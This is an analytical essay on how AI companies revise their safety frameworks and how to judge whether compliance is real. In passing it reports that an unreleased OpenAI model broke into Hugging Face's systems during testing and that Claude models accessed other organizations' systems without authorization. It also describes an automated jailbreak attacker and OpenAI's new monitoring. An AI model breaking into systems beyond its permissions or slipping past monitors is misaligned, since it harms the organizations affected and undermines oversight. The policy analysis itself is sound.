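One goal Anthropic set in February 2026 was to improve its red-teaming, which means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses. Anthropic pays outsiders who find jailbreaks, and it aimed to find them at least as well as all those outsiders together by January 1, 2027. It was only moderately confident that it would succeed. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), it met the goal on October 6, almost three months early. It had built an automated attacker and compared it with the outsiders on eight questions about biological weapons, each against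 three generations of the filters that block dangerous answers. The automated attacker beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It needed one or two days, while the outsiders had weeks or months.

This counts in Anthropic's favor because the company named the goal and how it would judge success before it knew the result, and because the new tool should help it find holes in its filters sooner. But Anthropic also chose the questions and judged the outcome. The 24 comparisons are not fully independent, because the set uses each of the same eight questions three times. The goal also covered chemical weapons, but the published comparison mentions only filters for biological weapons.

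Anthropic's record on its other goals is mixed. On October 19, 18 days after the deadline, it retired a goal to keep its models in line with its published principles. It had done much of the work but had tested its methods less extensively than it intended. It had also stopped routinely checking samples of its training data for conflicts with those principles, because the checks found nothing that its existing reviews had missed. That is a sensible reason to stop if the existing reviews are good. Earlier in the year, Anthropic postponed part of a project on extreme security from May to September, saying that working on ordinary security first would improve safety more. Karnofsky had complained that the old policy made such choices difficult.

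One of Anthropic's Risk Reports disclosed a more troubling problem. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that roughly 50,000 people, vetted by outside vendors rather than Anthropic, could use models without the blocking filters. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logging of suspicious messages. Many of the vendors had no screening that would have stopped even the less capable attackers Anthropic worries about. According to the report, such an attacker could probably have got a job at one of these vendors before April 2026.

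Anthropic's ASL-3 protections are supposed to include controls on who can use a model without filters, so its practice was weaker than its policy suggested. Comparing versions of the policy would not have revealed this. Outsiders know about it because Anthropic disclosed it in the kind of report introduced by version 3.0, a rewrite that many of them saw as a retreat.

### OpenAI's second and third drafts

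OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and a second version in April 2025. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) classed the second version's provisions by how much freedom they leave OpenAI. They found that the framework requests some safety measures and allows others, but demands none. This is less damning than it sounds, because they define a demand as something nobody can work around, and they note that the framework is only a PDF file. Probably no company's policy could demand anything by that definition.

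The more informative finding is that OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group can only recommend safeguards. The chief executive can reject its advice or decide without it, and a board committee oversees these decisions. Judging by the research on American employers, the group's limited authority probably matters more than most of the framework's wording.

The second version also deleted the "low" and "medium" levels from its scale of dangerous capabilities. Coggins and colleagues argue that this encourages OpenAI to release models with a medium ability to cause severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said it removed the two levels because they "were not operationally involved" in its safety work. If so, the levels in the first version looked precise but had little use, and removing them should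 have changed little in practice.

OpenAI's second framework also dropped persuasion, a risk for which the company had rated its o1 model "medium" under the first. The second tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. OpenAI therefore already had experience assessing persuasion when the European code required companies to assess harmful manipulation. The thin section on manipulation in its 2026 compliance document probably reflects a decision about priorities more than a lack of preparation.

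In August 2026 OpenAI changed its practice before it changed its safety framework. On August 7 it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the framework's "critical" level for cyberattacks. During testing, another unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On August 18 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework because of these two events, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

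By then OpenAI had introduced new monitoring. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the system samples every token a model processes, aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and adds roughly 20% to the computing required. OpenAI now requires it for reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behavior, on all its most capable models. The company also paused about two weeks of this training and put its largest training run on hold. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, OpenAI stops the process that triggered it, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

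OpenAI is unlikely to have made such an expensive change for convenience. But it had not been monitoring the model that escaped because, as its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained, it had underestimated what the model could do. Its response shows that it can learn from an accident. The response is weaker evidence that OpenAI would have done the work without one, because even a fairly careless company might have acted after such a public failure.

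OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's release on September 3, sixteen days after the company said it was rewriting its rules. By then OpenAI had confirmed that the model met the critical threshold, and it said it had significantly strengthened its protections. New rules written around this launch may mostly describe what OpenAI had already decided to do for Astra.

### Reading a rule narrowly

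A company can get much of the effect of revising its safety framework by reading the existing text narrowly. Critics accuse OpenAI, Google and xAI of doing roughly this in the disputes over GPT-5.3-Codex, Deep Think and the MASK honesty test.

Gallagher notes that, in the introduction to the model's safety report, OpenAI says it is "activating associated safeguards." On page 29, OpenAI acknowledges that these measures may not appear to meet the framework's standard, so somebody at the company had evidently noticed the problem before the launch. OpenAI's reply that the wording was ambiguous would be more convincing if the company had amended the wording before then. But OpenAI raised the point in its own report, so it can't have been trying hard to hide it.

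Google said its Deep Think update ran on Gemini 3 Pro. A week later, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate report on that model's tests. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on the new model, and that the public therefore used an unannounced model for seven days while Google pointed to tests of the old one. The dates make this plausible but don't prove it. If Google did run the additional tests it later mentioned, its fault may have been poor disclosure.

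xAI's defense, that its limit on dishonesty didn't apply to a coding model, is the weakest. Gallagher replies that losing control is arguably a greater danger with a model that acts on its own, as coding models do. And xAI can hardly have learned much in the week after it published the limit.

### Clauses about competitors

Some frameworks let a company relax its safeguards if a competitor has weaker ones. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six of the 13 organizations with frameworks in October 2025 made some comparison of this kind. The table shows how these comparisons spread through revisions at the three companies that had published more than one version of their framework.

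| Company | First version | Later versions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Could relax its rules only in an "extreme emergency", after consulting governments (2023) | Could relax them if a competitor reached a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards (2024) |
| OpenAI | No such clause (2023) | Could adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones (2025) |
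| Google DeepMind | No such clause (2024) | Following its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones (February 2025); removed that sentence but kept a comparison for security (September 2025) |

Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all included comparisons in their first frameworks, published in February 2025. Meta's was probably the most important, because a model reached the "critical" threshold only if a catastrophe couldn't happen without that model, so a competitor's equally dangerous model could keep Meta's below the threshold.

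Anthropic and OpenAI justified their clauses by arguing that if a dangerous model is already available without safeguards, safeguards on a similar one do little to protect the public. OpenAI added that it would stay more protective than the competitor and would publicly announce any change to its requirements.

Williams and colleagues think this reasoning often fails. A company may overestimate a competitor's model or fail to notice its safeguards, many of which are secret. Two models with different strengths can also be more dangerous together than either alone. And some harms, such as bad medical advice, grow with the number of users, so a second unsafe model makes them worse. Even if each company accepts only a small increase in risk, the increases can add up.

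Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy reversed the direction of its clause. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, it now promises to match their overall level of protection, delaying its own models if necessary. A single careless competitor would therefore release Anthropic from the promise, which covers only models that cross the threshold for automated research. Anthropic also promises a significant effort to copy any competitor's safeguard that is clearly better and no more expensive, though it won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

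These clauses make it harder to treat each revision as separate evidence. If one company relaxes a rule and three others follow, those three may be reacting to the first company's decision.

### "Moving the goalposts"

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators for the Future of Life Institute's 2026 AI Safety Index. The reviewers said Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or removed commitments to pause development at specified danger thresholds. They called this "moving the goalposts" and said it had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

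Yet these four companies also ranked highest. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and Meta rose from sixth to fourth. The failing grades went to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Counting withdrawn promises to pause would penalize only companies that had made such promises, since the others had none to withdraw.

The institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk, and its reviewers broadly agree with that goal. The reviewers relied mainly on public documents, and four of the nine companies, including xAI and Mistral, did not answer the institute's survey. Mistral told Axios that the index penalizes companies that publish their models' weights, because those companies' customers decide which safeguards to add.

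Meta has renamed its framework, but outsiders can't learn anything about its practice from that alone. Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, quotes Meta's promise to proceed only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels" and objects that Meta itself decides what is acceptable. OpenAI also decides this for itself under its compliance document, as does Anthropic, in most circumstances, under its policy.

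### Learning, competition or convenience

If companies revise their frameworks because they have learned something, some revisions are likely to add requirements, and the companies should be able to say what they learned. OpenAI's new monitoring, Anthropic's longer testing deadline, and the Trust's new power to demand reviews all fit this well. If convenience is the main reason, companies are likely to relax a rule shortly before it would burden them. Anthropic's security change in May 2025 fits that pattern best, and the narrow readings by OpenAI and xAI have the same timing.

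Anthropic gives competition as its main reason for dropping its promise to pause. Gallagher reports that its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME the company couldn't make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead." But Anthropic says in the policy that the situation it fears, in which it pauses while less careful developers carry on, has not yet arisen. Karnofsky adds that the poor prospects for regulation were not new and that he had pushed for the change for about a year. Competition also can't explain every revision. Google removed its sentence about other companies' protocols in September 2025, when its competitors were presumably at least as much of a threat as in February.

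For version 3.0, competition and convenience are hard to separate. The promise was becoming a disadvantage because competitors had not made the same one, and Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the higher thresholds within two years. Karnofsky argues that a company with little interest in safety would keep such a promise for show, then abandon it once it clearly became a disadvantage. Anthropic dropped its promise before that point and published its reasons. This is some evidence of good faith, but not strong evidence, because a company that cared mainly about its reputation might also prefer to drop a promise before anyone could accuse it of breaking one.

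## What else could explain a company's response?

Factors other than competition and convenience can also make a company's response to a revised standard misleading. They can make a company that only completes checklists look careful, or a careful company look indifferent. Most of them can be checked, at least partly, against existing documents and scores.

### Money and staff

A company that is short of money or staff can seem to be complying only for show even when it is sincere. Like some of the firms that were slow to adopt the 2013 internal-control framework, it may want to meet a new requirement but have nobody free to do the work. A rich company can look more sincere than it is, because it can hire people to write well about safety work that it barely does.

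Wang and colleagues found that the six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged about 74% on the White House commitments, while the other ten companies averaged about 41%. Wealth alone doesn't seem to explain the gap. The six include some of the world's richest companies, but Apple, which is richer than most of them, scored lowest. Apple had also signed last and had only about five months to publish evidence before the scoring.

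If a company missed items because it was short of money, they should mostly be the expensive ones. OpenAI had the highest score, yet it missed the points for reporting its model's limitations and suitable uses. A shortage of money is unlikely to be the reason, because reporting that information takes little more than the time to write it down.

A lack of money is an even weaker explanation under California's SB 53. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line* puts the combined market value of the five Bay Area companies the law covers at nearly $5.7 trillion. These companies could still be short of specialists, such as people who can design a realistic test for biological weapons.

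### Advance notice

A company that only follows the list can use advance notice to prepare for new items, and then look as if it had been doing the work all along. Companies had plenty of notice of the EU's Code of Practice, whose drafters planned to share a first version in November 2024, about 21 months before enforcement began in August 2026. Evidence of what a company did before the Code should therefore come from documents older than that first draft.

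Advance notice helps a company less with requirements that take a long time to meet. A company can write a policy in a week, but it can't quickly protect a model from theft by its own staff. Siméon Campos, the founder of SaferAI, which rates companies' safety frameworks, guessed in *The EU Code of Practice* (2025) that companies would have to fulfill about three-quarters of the Code's commitments by mid-2026. He doubted that the security requirements would be ready by then. If a company met one of these slow requirements soon after the first draft, it had probably started work before the draft for its own reasons.

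### Companies that help write the rules

A company may also pass a new requirement because it helped write it. The drafting process for the EU Code officially included AI companies. The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) announced that they could discuss the text directly with the independent experts chairing the work in all four drafting rounds. The AI Act had left the Code a lot to settle. According to *Regulating AI Agents*, lawmakers introduced the concept of general-purpose AI late and left the rules on it underspecified.

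Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation with the German group LobbyControl, found 15 US companies on the reported workshop invitation list. About 350 other organizations, including civil society groups and smaller businesses, had no access to the workshops. The investigators also obtained lobbying papers in which Google and Microsoft used identical wording to argue that large-scale illegal discrimination should not be a risk every company must assess. The third draft made assessing that risk optional. It also replaced a duty to check the copyright status of other people's datasets with a duty to make "reasonable efforts" to get information about it.

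Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying, and the order of events doesn't prove that the two companies caused the changes. Others may have asked for the changes, or the chairs may have had their own reasons. In *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025), a Commission spokesperson denied that anyone had received "structural favouring" and said all participants had the same opportunity to engage. That is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own announcement of special workshops. Campos counts more than ten of these workshops but considers them a strength, because few people understand how to manage frontier AI risks.

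California lawmakers narrowed SB 53 during its last weeks in the legislature. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists the changes and says they were meant "to address opposition concerns". The main opponents it names are business and technology associations. The table shows five of the changes.

| Subject | Earlier version of SB 53 | Final version |
|---|---|---|
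| Independent audits | Yearly from 2030 | None required |
| Maximum fine | $10 million | $1 million |
| Revenue above which the main duties apply | $100 million | $500 million |
| Risks from models a company uses internally | Public disclosure | Confidential summaries for the state |
| Theft of model weights | Report it if it could lead to safety risks | Report it only if someone is hurt or killed |

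It isn't clear who asked for which change. The office of Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the bill, told the San Francisco Public Press that the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics had taken part in the discussions. Wiener's office also said that Anthropic had given technical assistance and that Wiener had talked with TechNet, a trade group for large technology companies. But it couldn't say who had been involved in individual edits.

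The result was close to what leading companies already did. When Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill, it said the requirements "would formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". CSIS found the same pattern across the states. California's failed 2024 bill would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, but the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York contain no such duty. New York's lawmakers removed a duty to hold back high-risk models, and dropped mandatory outside evaluation after fierce opposition. CSIS also notes that largely the same companies gave regulators their views everywhere, so meeting several of these standards is not much more impressive than meeting one.

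This kind of influence inflates scores. Suppose lawmakers propose ten requirements, and a lab's existing practice meets five. If the lab persuades them to drop four of the other five, it will meet five out of six, or 83%, without changing its practice. In the model of the two labs, s is 50% for the original list and 83% for the final one.

The most informative requirements are therefore the ones that remained despite companies' objections. The EU Code still requires outside evaluators in many cases, although industry argued that this went beyond the AI Act. In its compliance document, OpenAI says only that it may seek input from outside experts, which is more informative than the fact that it has a framework. Illinois has also kept mandatory outside evaluation in its new law. But a company's objection doesn't show that it avoids outside testing, since it may do such testing willingly and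 still oppose legal rules on how to do it.

### Signing and refusing

Companies that already meet a voluntary code give up less by signing it, so signatories will have better practices than other companies even if the code changes nothing. Wang and colleagues suspected this of the first companies to sign the White House commitments. To tell whether a code changed anything, an analyst has to compare each company with its own earlier record, which is short for most AI companies.

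A refusal is just as hard to interpret, because a careful company may reject a requirement that it thinks is useless or harmful. *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) reports that Meta said in February 2025 that it wouldn't sign the EU Code, months before the text was final. Meta couldn't have been judging the final text, but it had read a draft and called it "regulatory overreach" in a lobbying paper. Nemitz, a former director at the European Commission, and Oueslati think that US companies also used refusal to show support for their own government, which opposed European digital rules. If so, Meta's refusal is weak evidence of either good or bad safety practice.

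Companies' claims that a rule is unworkable are not very reliable. Nemitz and Oueslati point out that Google once said it couldn't handle requests to remove personal information under Europe's "right to be forgotten", but it now removes hundreds of thousands of items a year.

A better test of good faith is what the company does instead. A serious alternative way for Meta to comply with the AI Act would support the generous interpretation. In August 2025, Campos described a less promising approach, a notice on Meta's model downloads telling people not to deploy the model in the EU. Campos expected European officials to reject the notice as a way of complying.

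### Changes that outsiders can't see

A company can improve its practice without publishing anything about it, and outsiders may then think it has only changed its paperwork. Campos thinks some companies already estimate the probability that a model will contribute to a disaster, but keep the figures private because they would look bad. The EU Code requires such estimates, though he expects them to be shared with governments and not with the public.

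SB 53 also keeps a lot of information from the public. The state exempts companies' summaries of internal risks from its public records law, and it can't review what companies redact from their published frameworks. Starting in January 2027, the state must report each year on serious incidents, but only in anonymous totals, so readers won't be able to tell companies apart.

Companies can also use secrecy as an excuse. Most earned no points for protecting model weights under the White House commitments, perhaps because they feared that disclosing more would help thieves. But Wang and colleagues found that for each of the three points available, at least one company had published enough to earn it, so the others could probably have said more without helping anybody steal a model.

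### Compliance that leaves the danger in place

Means-ends decoupling is the hardest of these explanations to detect, because the company does everything the standard requires. Under SB 53, if a thief copied a model's weights but nobody had yet been hurt, the company could comply fully without reporting the theft to the state as a critical incident, even though anyone with the copy could then train away the model's safeguards. Similarly, Wang and colleagues gave Meta a point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organizations, but noted that encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some child abuse.

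To solve this problem, an analyst needs a measure of the danger itself, because even more complete compliance data can't provide one. An example is how long skilled outsiders take to get past a model's safeguards before and after a revision. CSIS cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which warns that sophisticated attackers can often bypass current safeguards and that nobody knows how well many protections work in practice.

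### Other events in the same months

AI companies usually face several changes at once. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model because it was so good at finding software vulnerabilities. According to CSIS, this made the Trump administration, which had opposed most AI regulation, much more concerned about safety. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let a federal center test their models before release, and in June the White House published a voluntary system for such testing. OpenAI's compliance document came out in May, and enforcement of the EU Code began in August.

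If a company strengthened its tests that summer, it may have been responding to the Code, to Washington or to Mythos. An observer could credit a rule for a change that a new danger caused, or conclude that a company never took the old rule seriously when it was reacting to a political shift against regulation.

The tests a company changed can help show whether it was responding to Mythos or the Code. Mythos gave companies a strong reason to improve their work on cyberattacks, but hardly any reason to start testing whether models can manipulate people. The Code required both. If a company improved only its cyberattack tests, it was probably responding to the new danger. New work on manipulation would suggest that it was responding to the Code.

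### Comparing affected and unaffected companies

A difference-in-differences comparison could help separate these causes. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether SB 53 led companies to publish more of their risk assessments. In this invented example, companies above the $500 million revenue threshold publish 50% of the items on a list before the law, and smaller developers publish 40%. A year later, the figures are 80% and 60%. The larger companies gained 30 points and the smaller ones 20, so the estimated effect of the law is 10 points.

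The estimate assumes that, without the law, the larger companies would also have gained 20 points on average. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2022) calls this the parallel trends assumption. The larger companies may start from a higher level, as they do here, but they can't already be improving faster. Mythos could easily break this assumption, because larger companies tend to have the most capable models, and a scare about capabilities would probably put more pressure on them than on small ones.

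Researchers often check whether the two groups were moving together before the change. Roth and colleagues warn that such checks often miss real differences, and most AI companies' frameworks are too new to provide much history. One alternative is to assume that any departure from parallel trends after the law was no bigger than the largest one before it. If the gap between the groups changed by at most 8 points in a year before the law, the estimate of 10 points becomes a range from 2 to 18.

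The method also assumes that companies didn't react before the law took effect, but Anthropic published its compliance framework almost two weeks before that. And it assumes that the law didn't affect the comparison group. Smaller frontier developers have some lighter duties under SB 53, though, and companies may copy one another or relax their safeguards when a competitor does.

### Too few companies

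Even if all these assumptions held, there are very few companies to compare. *Inference with few treated units* (Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich, 2025) reports simulations of a standard statistical test on data with no real effect. The test should have falsely detected an effect 5% of the time. It did so 22% of the time with 100 unaffected units and three affected ones, and 84% of the time with a single affected unit.

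A permutation test better reflects the uncertainty that comes from having few units. *Placebo inference on treatment effects when the number of clusters is small* (2018) describes a version in which the analyst treats each possible combination of units in turn as if it were the affected one, then counts how many combinations give a result at least as large as the real one.

Suppose a revision affects three of seven companies. There are 35 ways to choose three companies from seven. If the three affected companies improved more than all the others, only the real combination gives so large a result. The one-sided p-value, the chance of a result at least this large if the revision did nothing, is then 1/35, or about 0.03. That is the lowest p-value possible, however much the three companies improved. If one unaffected company improved slightly more than the affected company that improved least,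 one other combination would give a larger result, and the p-value would be 2/35, or about 0.06, which is above the usual 5% threshold.

If an analyst compared Meta with five companies that signed the EU Code, the smallest possible p-value would be 1/6, or about 0.17, because only one of the six companies is affected. Even if Meta's practice deteriorated the most, that would happen by chance one time in six. Scoring each company on a thousand items instead of ten would make the scores more precise, but it wouldn't lower the smallest possible p-value, which depends on the number of companies.

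It is unclear which companies SB 53 affects. The San Francisco Public Press counts Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. CSIS, relying on outside estimates of the computing used for each model, thinks the law would in practice cover only OpenAI and xAI. In a comparison of seven companies, there are 21 ways to choose the affected ones whether the law covers two or five, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.05 in both cases.

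These p-values are also somewhat too low, because they are calculated as if every combination of companies was equally likely to have been affected. California chose companies by size, and companies decided whether to sign the EU Code.

### Following a single decision

When there are too few companies for statistical analysis, an analyst can study one decision in detail, a method political scientists call process tracing. The analyst lists the possible explanations, works out what evidence each would have left, and looks for that evidence in dated documents, meeting records and interviews.

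Some evidence must exist if an explanation is true, so failing to find it in a thorough search counts heavily against that explanation. This is called a hoop test. Other evidence would be very surprising unless the explanation were true. Finding it strongly supports the explanation, like finding a suspect with a smoking gun, but failing to find it counts little against it.

In May 2025, for example, Anthropic stopped promising protection against sophisticated insiders. The company said a new view of the risk drove the change. If so, somebody at Anthropic should have written an analysis of insider theft before the decision. If the analysis was written only afterward, the company's explanation would fail this hoop test. An internal review that found the insider protections wouldn't be ready in time would be smoking-gun evidence that the company changed the rule because it couldn't meet it.

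No such documents are public. The closest is Holden Karnofsky's account, which supports the second explanation but is one person's recollection, months later. Campos suspects both explanations are partly true. He would rather Anthropic changed its commitment than broke it, but he dislikes that the company attributed the change only to a new view of the risk.

The arithmetic is similar to that for the two labs. If a document is ten times as likely to exist under one explanation as under another, finding it multiplies the odds of the first explanation over the second by ten, even though it concerns only one company. A few independent documents that are this informative could settle a question that a permutation test could not.

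Evidence about a company's decisions is hard to get because the company holds most of it and can choose to publish only what helps its case. Former employees, leaks and lawsuits sometimes reveal more. In *McDowell*, the employment case about the rule against nepotism, the judges could see how the employer had used its rule in practice and didn't have to rely on the wording.

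## How could the next revisions be used as a test?

Nobody has yet designed a revision of an AI safety standard to test companies. Companies usually had months of notice, often helped write the requirements, and mostly faced them at the same time, which makes the past revisions less useful as tests. Whoever writes the next revisions could easily avoid some of these problems, and several changes are due between the end of 2026 and 2028.

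### Making a revision harder to prepare for

The simplest improvement is to hold some items back until the assessment. Koretz and Béguin's self-monitoring assessments do this inside an ordinary school test. Most questions are of the familiar kind, and a few audit questions cover the same content in a way teachers couldn't have predicted. The children answer both kinds on the same day, which avoids the problem of children trying less hard on a separate test that doesn't count. An assessor of AI companies could publish 90 requirements and hold back ten more about the same dangers. The ten would need replacing after each use, because companies would then know them.

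An assessor can also choose at random among requirements that are about equally hard, as IIHS does when it tests the strength of car roofs. Mays writes in *Driver, Passenger May Not Get Same Crash Protection* that IIHS engineers test either the driver's or the passenger's side at random, so carmakers have to reinforce both. A carmaker that reinforced only one side of a single model would go undetected half the time. If it did this on ten models, the chance of going undetected on all of them would be 1 in 1,024. For an AI company, the assessor could pick at random which of the past year's model releases to examine. But as in Lazear's argument about speeding, random checks with a small penalty may lead a company to ignore all of the requirements.

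Staggered start dates would help with the problem of having so few companies to study. Suppose six companies come under a new rule one at a time, three months apart, in a random order. If each company's practice improved just after its own start date, only one of the 720 possible orders would fit perfectly, so a permutation test could give a p-value as low as 1/720, or about 0.001. If all six started on the same day, there would be no unaffected company to compare them with. Real results would be less clear, because companies waiting their turn can prepare early.

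A revision should also keep enough old items to show whether a company has changed in general. The 2025 transparency index kept nine. If a company passes about 80% of its items, and the items are independent, its pass rate on nine has a standard error of about 13 percentage points. With 36 items, the error would be about 7 points.

Analysts should write down their predictions before they see any results, including which requirements they think reduce risk and how large a gap would change their minds. They can ask the companies for predictions too. Before IIHS published its 2016 passenger-side results, Cars.com asked every major carmaker whether it had strengthened only the driver's side. Mays reports that Honda claimed the same protection on both sides and that Hyundai said it worked to provide equivalent protection. Toyota called the information proprietary, and GM and Nissan didn't respond.

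In the trial that followed, the Hyundai was rated good on the passenger side, the Honda acceptable, the Nissan marginal and the Toyota poor. GM hadn't answered, but its Buick was also rated acceptable, so a refusal to answer proves little. Still, asking the question takes almost no effort, and if a company answers falsely, there is a record of it.

### Fair notice and fast paperwork

A company can reasonably object to being fined for breaking a rule it couldn't have known about, and a court might well agree. One solution is to publish every duty and keep only the check secret, as the hospital inspectors do with their dates. This shows whether a company carries out all the published duties, but not what it would do about a danger they don't cover.

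Using unlisted items is easier to justify if failing them carries no penalty. IIHS's first passenger-side ratings, for example, were only provisional. A voluntary index can add items without warning because a low score can bring only bad publicity, but companies may then decline to take part, as most of those contacted for the transparency index did in 2025.

Another objection, and a good one, is that constant revision rewards companies that can produce documents quickly. In the model of the two labs, Lab A's ordinary work meets 80% of new items and Lab B's meets 20%. Suppose that within a few weeks Lab B's large compliance team can fix half of the items it would have failed, while Lab A's small team can fix a tenth. Lab B then passes 60% and Lab A 82%, so the gap shrinks from 60 points to 22. If revisions came every few months, both labs would also have a reason to hire writers instead of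 engineers.

Assessors can reduce this advantage by accepting only evidence from before the announcement, such as last year's test logs. It would also help to keep the main duties unchanged for years and vary only the sample that assessors check.

### Evidence of practice

Policies are easy to collect but don't show what a company does. The table lists evidence that comes closer to showing this, and an analyst should gather it before and after a revision.

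| Evidence | What to compare | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Test records | Whether testing finished before the decision to release | Tests can be punctual and pointless |
| Staff and computing budgets | How much goes to safety work | A company can relabel existing work as safety |
| Delayed releases | Launch plans from before the test results | Bugs and chip shortages also cause delays |
| Incident reports | Who found the problem, and how soon | New reporting rules raise the count |
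| Staff interviews | What happened after somebody raised a concern | Staff may fear retaliation |

Incident counts will be especially hard to interpret in 2027 because new reporting demands will probably raise them even if models become safer. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the White House's AI task force told companies in October 2026 to report rogue behavior by their models. Illinois will require reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours starting in January 2027, according to a summary by the vendor Carahsoft.

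A company that discloses several incidents may just be looking harder than one that discloses none. Anthropic has reported four cases of Claude models getting into other organizations' systems without authorization (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The share of incidents that a company finds before outsiders do is probably a better measure than the total.

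### What an outside reviewer could examine

Outsiders can't get most of this evidence without the company's help. A possible solution is a third-party compliance review, in which an independent reviewer checks whether a company follows its own safety framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes how such reviews could work and suggests three levels of ambition.

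| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A Big Four accounting firm | Also a firm that tests AI models | Also other specialists |
| Evidence | Organization charts, board minutes, public documents | Also internal procedures and staff interviews | Also daily operations, models and computer systems |
| Method | Check the framework as written | Turn key promises into specific controls | Use a detailed set of controls |
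| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| If the company fails | No delay to its plans | Some actions wait until it fixes a few key areas | Some actions wait until it fixes more key areas |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Yearly | Yearly |

The accounting firms have long experience with compliance work and handling secrets, but they know little about advanced AI. Firms that test AI models have the opposite strengths. Homewood and colleagues therefore favor combining the two for all but the cheapest reviews. METR, where one of the paper's authors worked, is one of these testing firms.

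A minimalist review would be nearly useless for telling whether a company follows the standard in practice or only on paper, because it relies on the documents that a company complying only on paper is most likely to have in order. A comprehensive review is much better because it breaks each promise into controls, such as naming two people to monitor whether the safety argument for a released model still holds, and the reviewer tests a random set of them.

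Reviewers with such access charge for their time, staff have to answer their questions, and lawyers may have to supervise what the reviewers see. Some of these costs are the same for a small company as for a large one. Reviewers can also leak secrets. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public firms between 2000 and 2020.

The reviewer may also reach the wrong answer. Reviewers want to keep large clients, and employees may hold back concerns because they fear retaliation or think that nothing will change. A company also has a legal reason to stay silent, since a record that it knew about a danger and did nothing could be used against it in court. Anonymous surveys and private interviews may ease employees' fears.

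Homewood and colleagues warn that staff may behave differently around a scheduled review. They add that this can help if a model release triggers the review, because people will then be most careful when the risk is highest. An analyst who wants to know how the company behaves in an ordinary month would still need a review at another time.

### Four changes to watch

| Change | Status in early December 2026 |
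|---|---|
| Six companies hire outside auditors | Promised by December 31, 2026; voluntary |
| The same companies adopt minimum standards for internal controls | Promised by January 31, 2027; voluntary |
| Illinois requires yearly independent audits | Law signed in July 2026; audits start in 2028 |
| California sets its own safety standards and oversees auditors | Recommendations published November 18, 2026; not yet law |

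The first two come from an accord that Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. It calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee all of this. Mascellino reports that it creates no new legal duty, though Trump called it morally binding. The companies agreed on dates at a meeting with the task force on December 3.

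Meeting the first deadline will show almost nothing about a company's safety practice, since signing a contract with an auditor is quick. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The contract itself would be more informative. An analyst could place each contract on Homewood and colleagues' three levels by looking at what the auditor may see and whether a bad finding can delay a release. If a company chose a comprehensive contract when a minimalist one would have met the promise, that would be fairly good evidence that its safety practice has substance.

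The January deadline covers what the White House calls "minimum internal standards", quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Companies are also supposed to aim for a board committee meeting on compliance by then. If a company's new standards list only controls it already had in September, it may have had good practices or made no effort. New controls would be more informative, but they could also have more than one cause. For example, the accord asks companies to make sure their models don't break into outside systems, but several signatories had just had incidents of that kind and had reason to fix the problem whether or not they signed.

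California's proposals would produce the best evidence if they became law. The state would set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout a model's development, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Companies could no longer pass by following easy rules they wrote themselves.

The experts behind the proposals also want the state to license auditors and consider assigning them to companies, much as the researchers in Gujarat assigned auditors to factories. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) quotes Rif Saurous of METR, who told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies.

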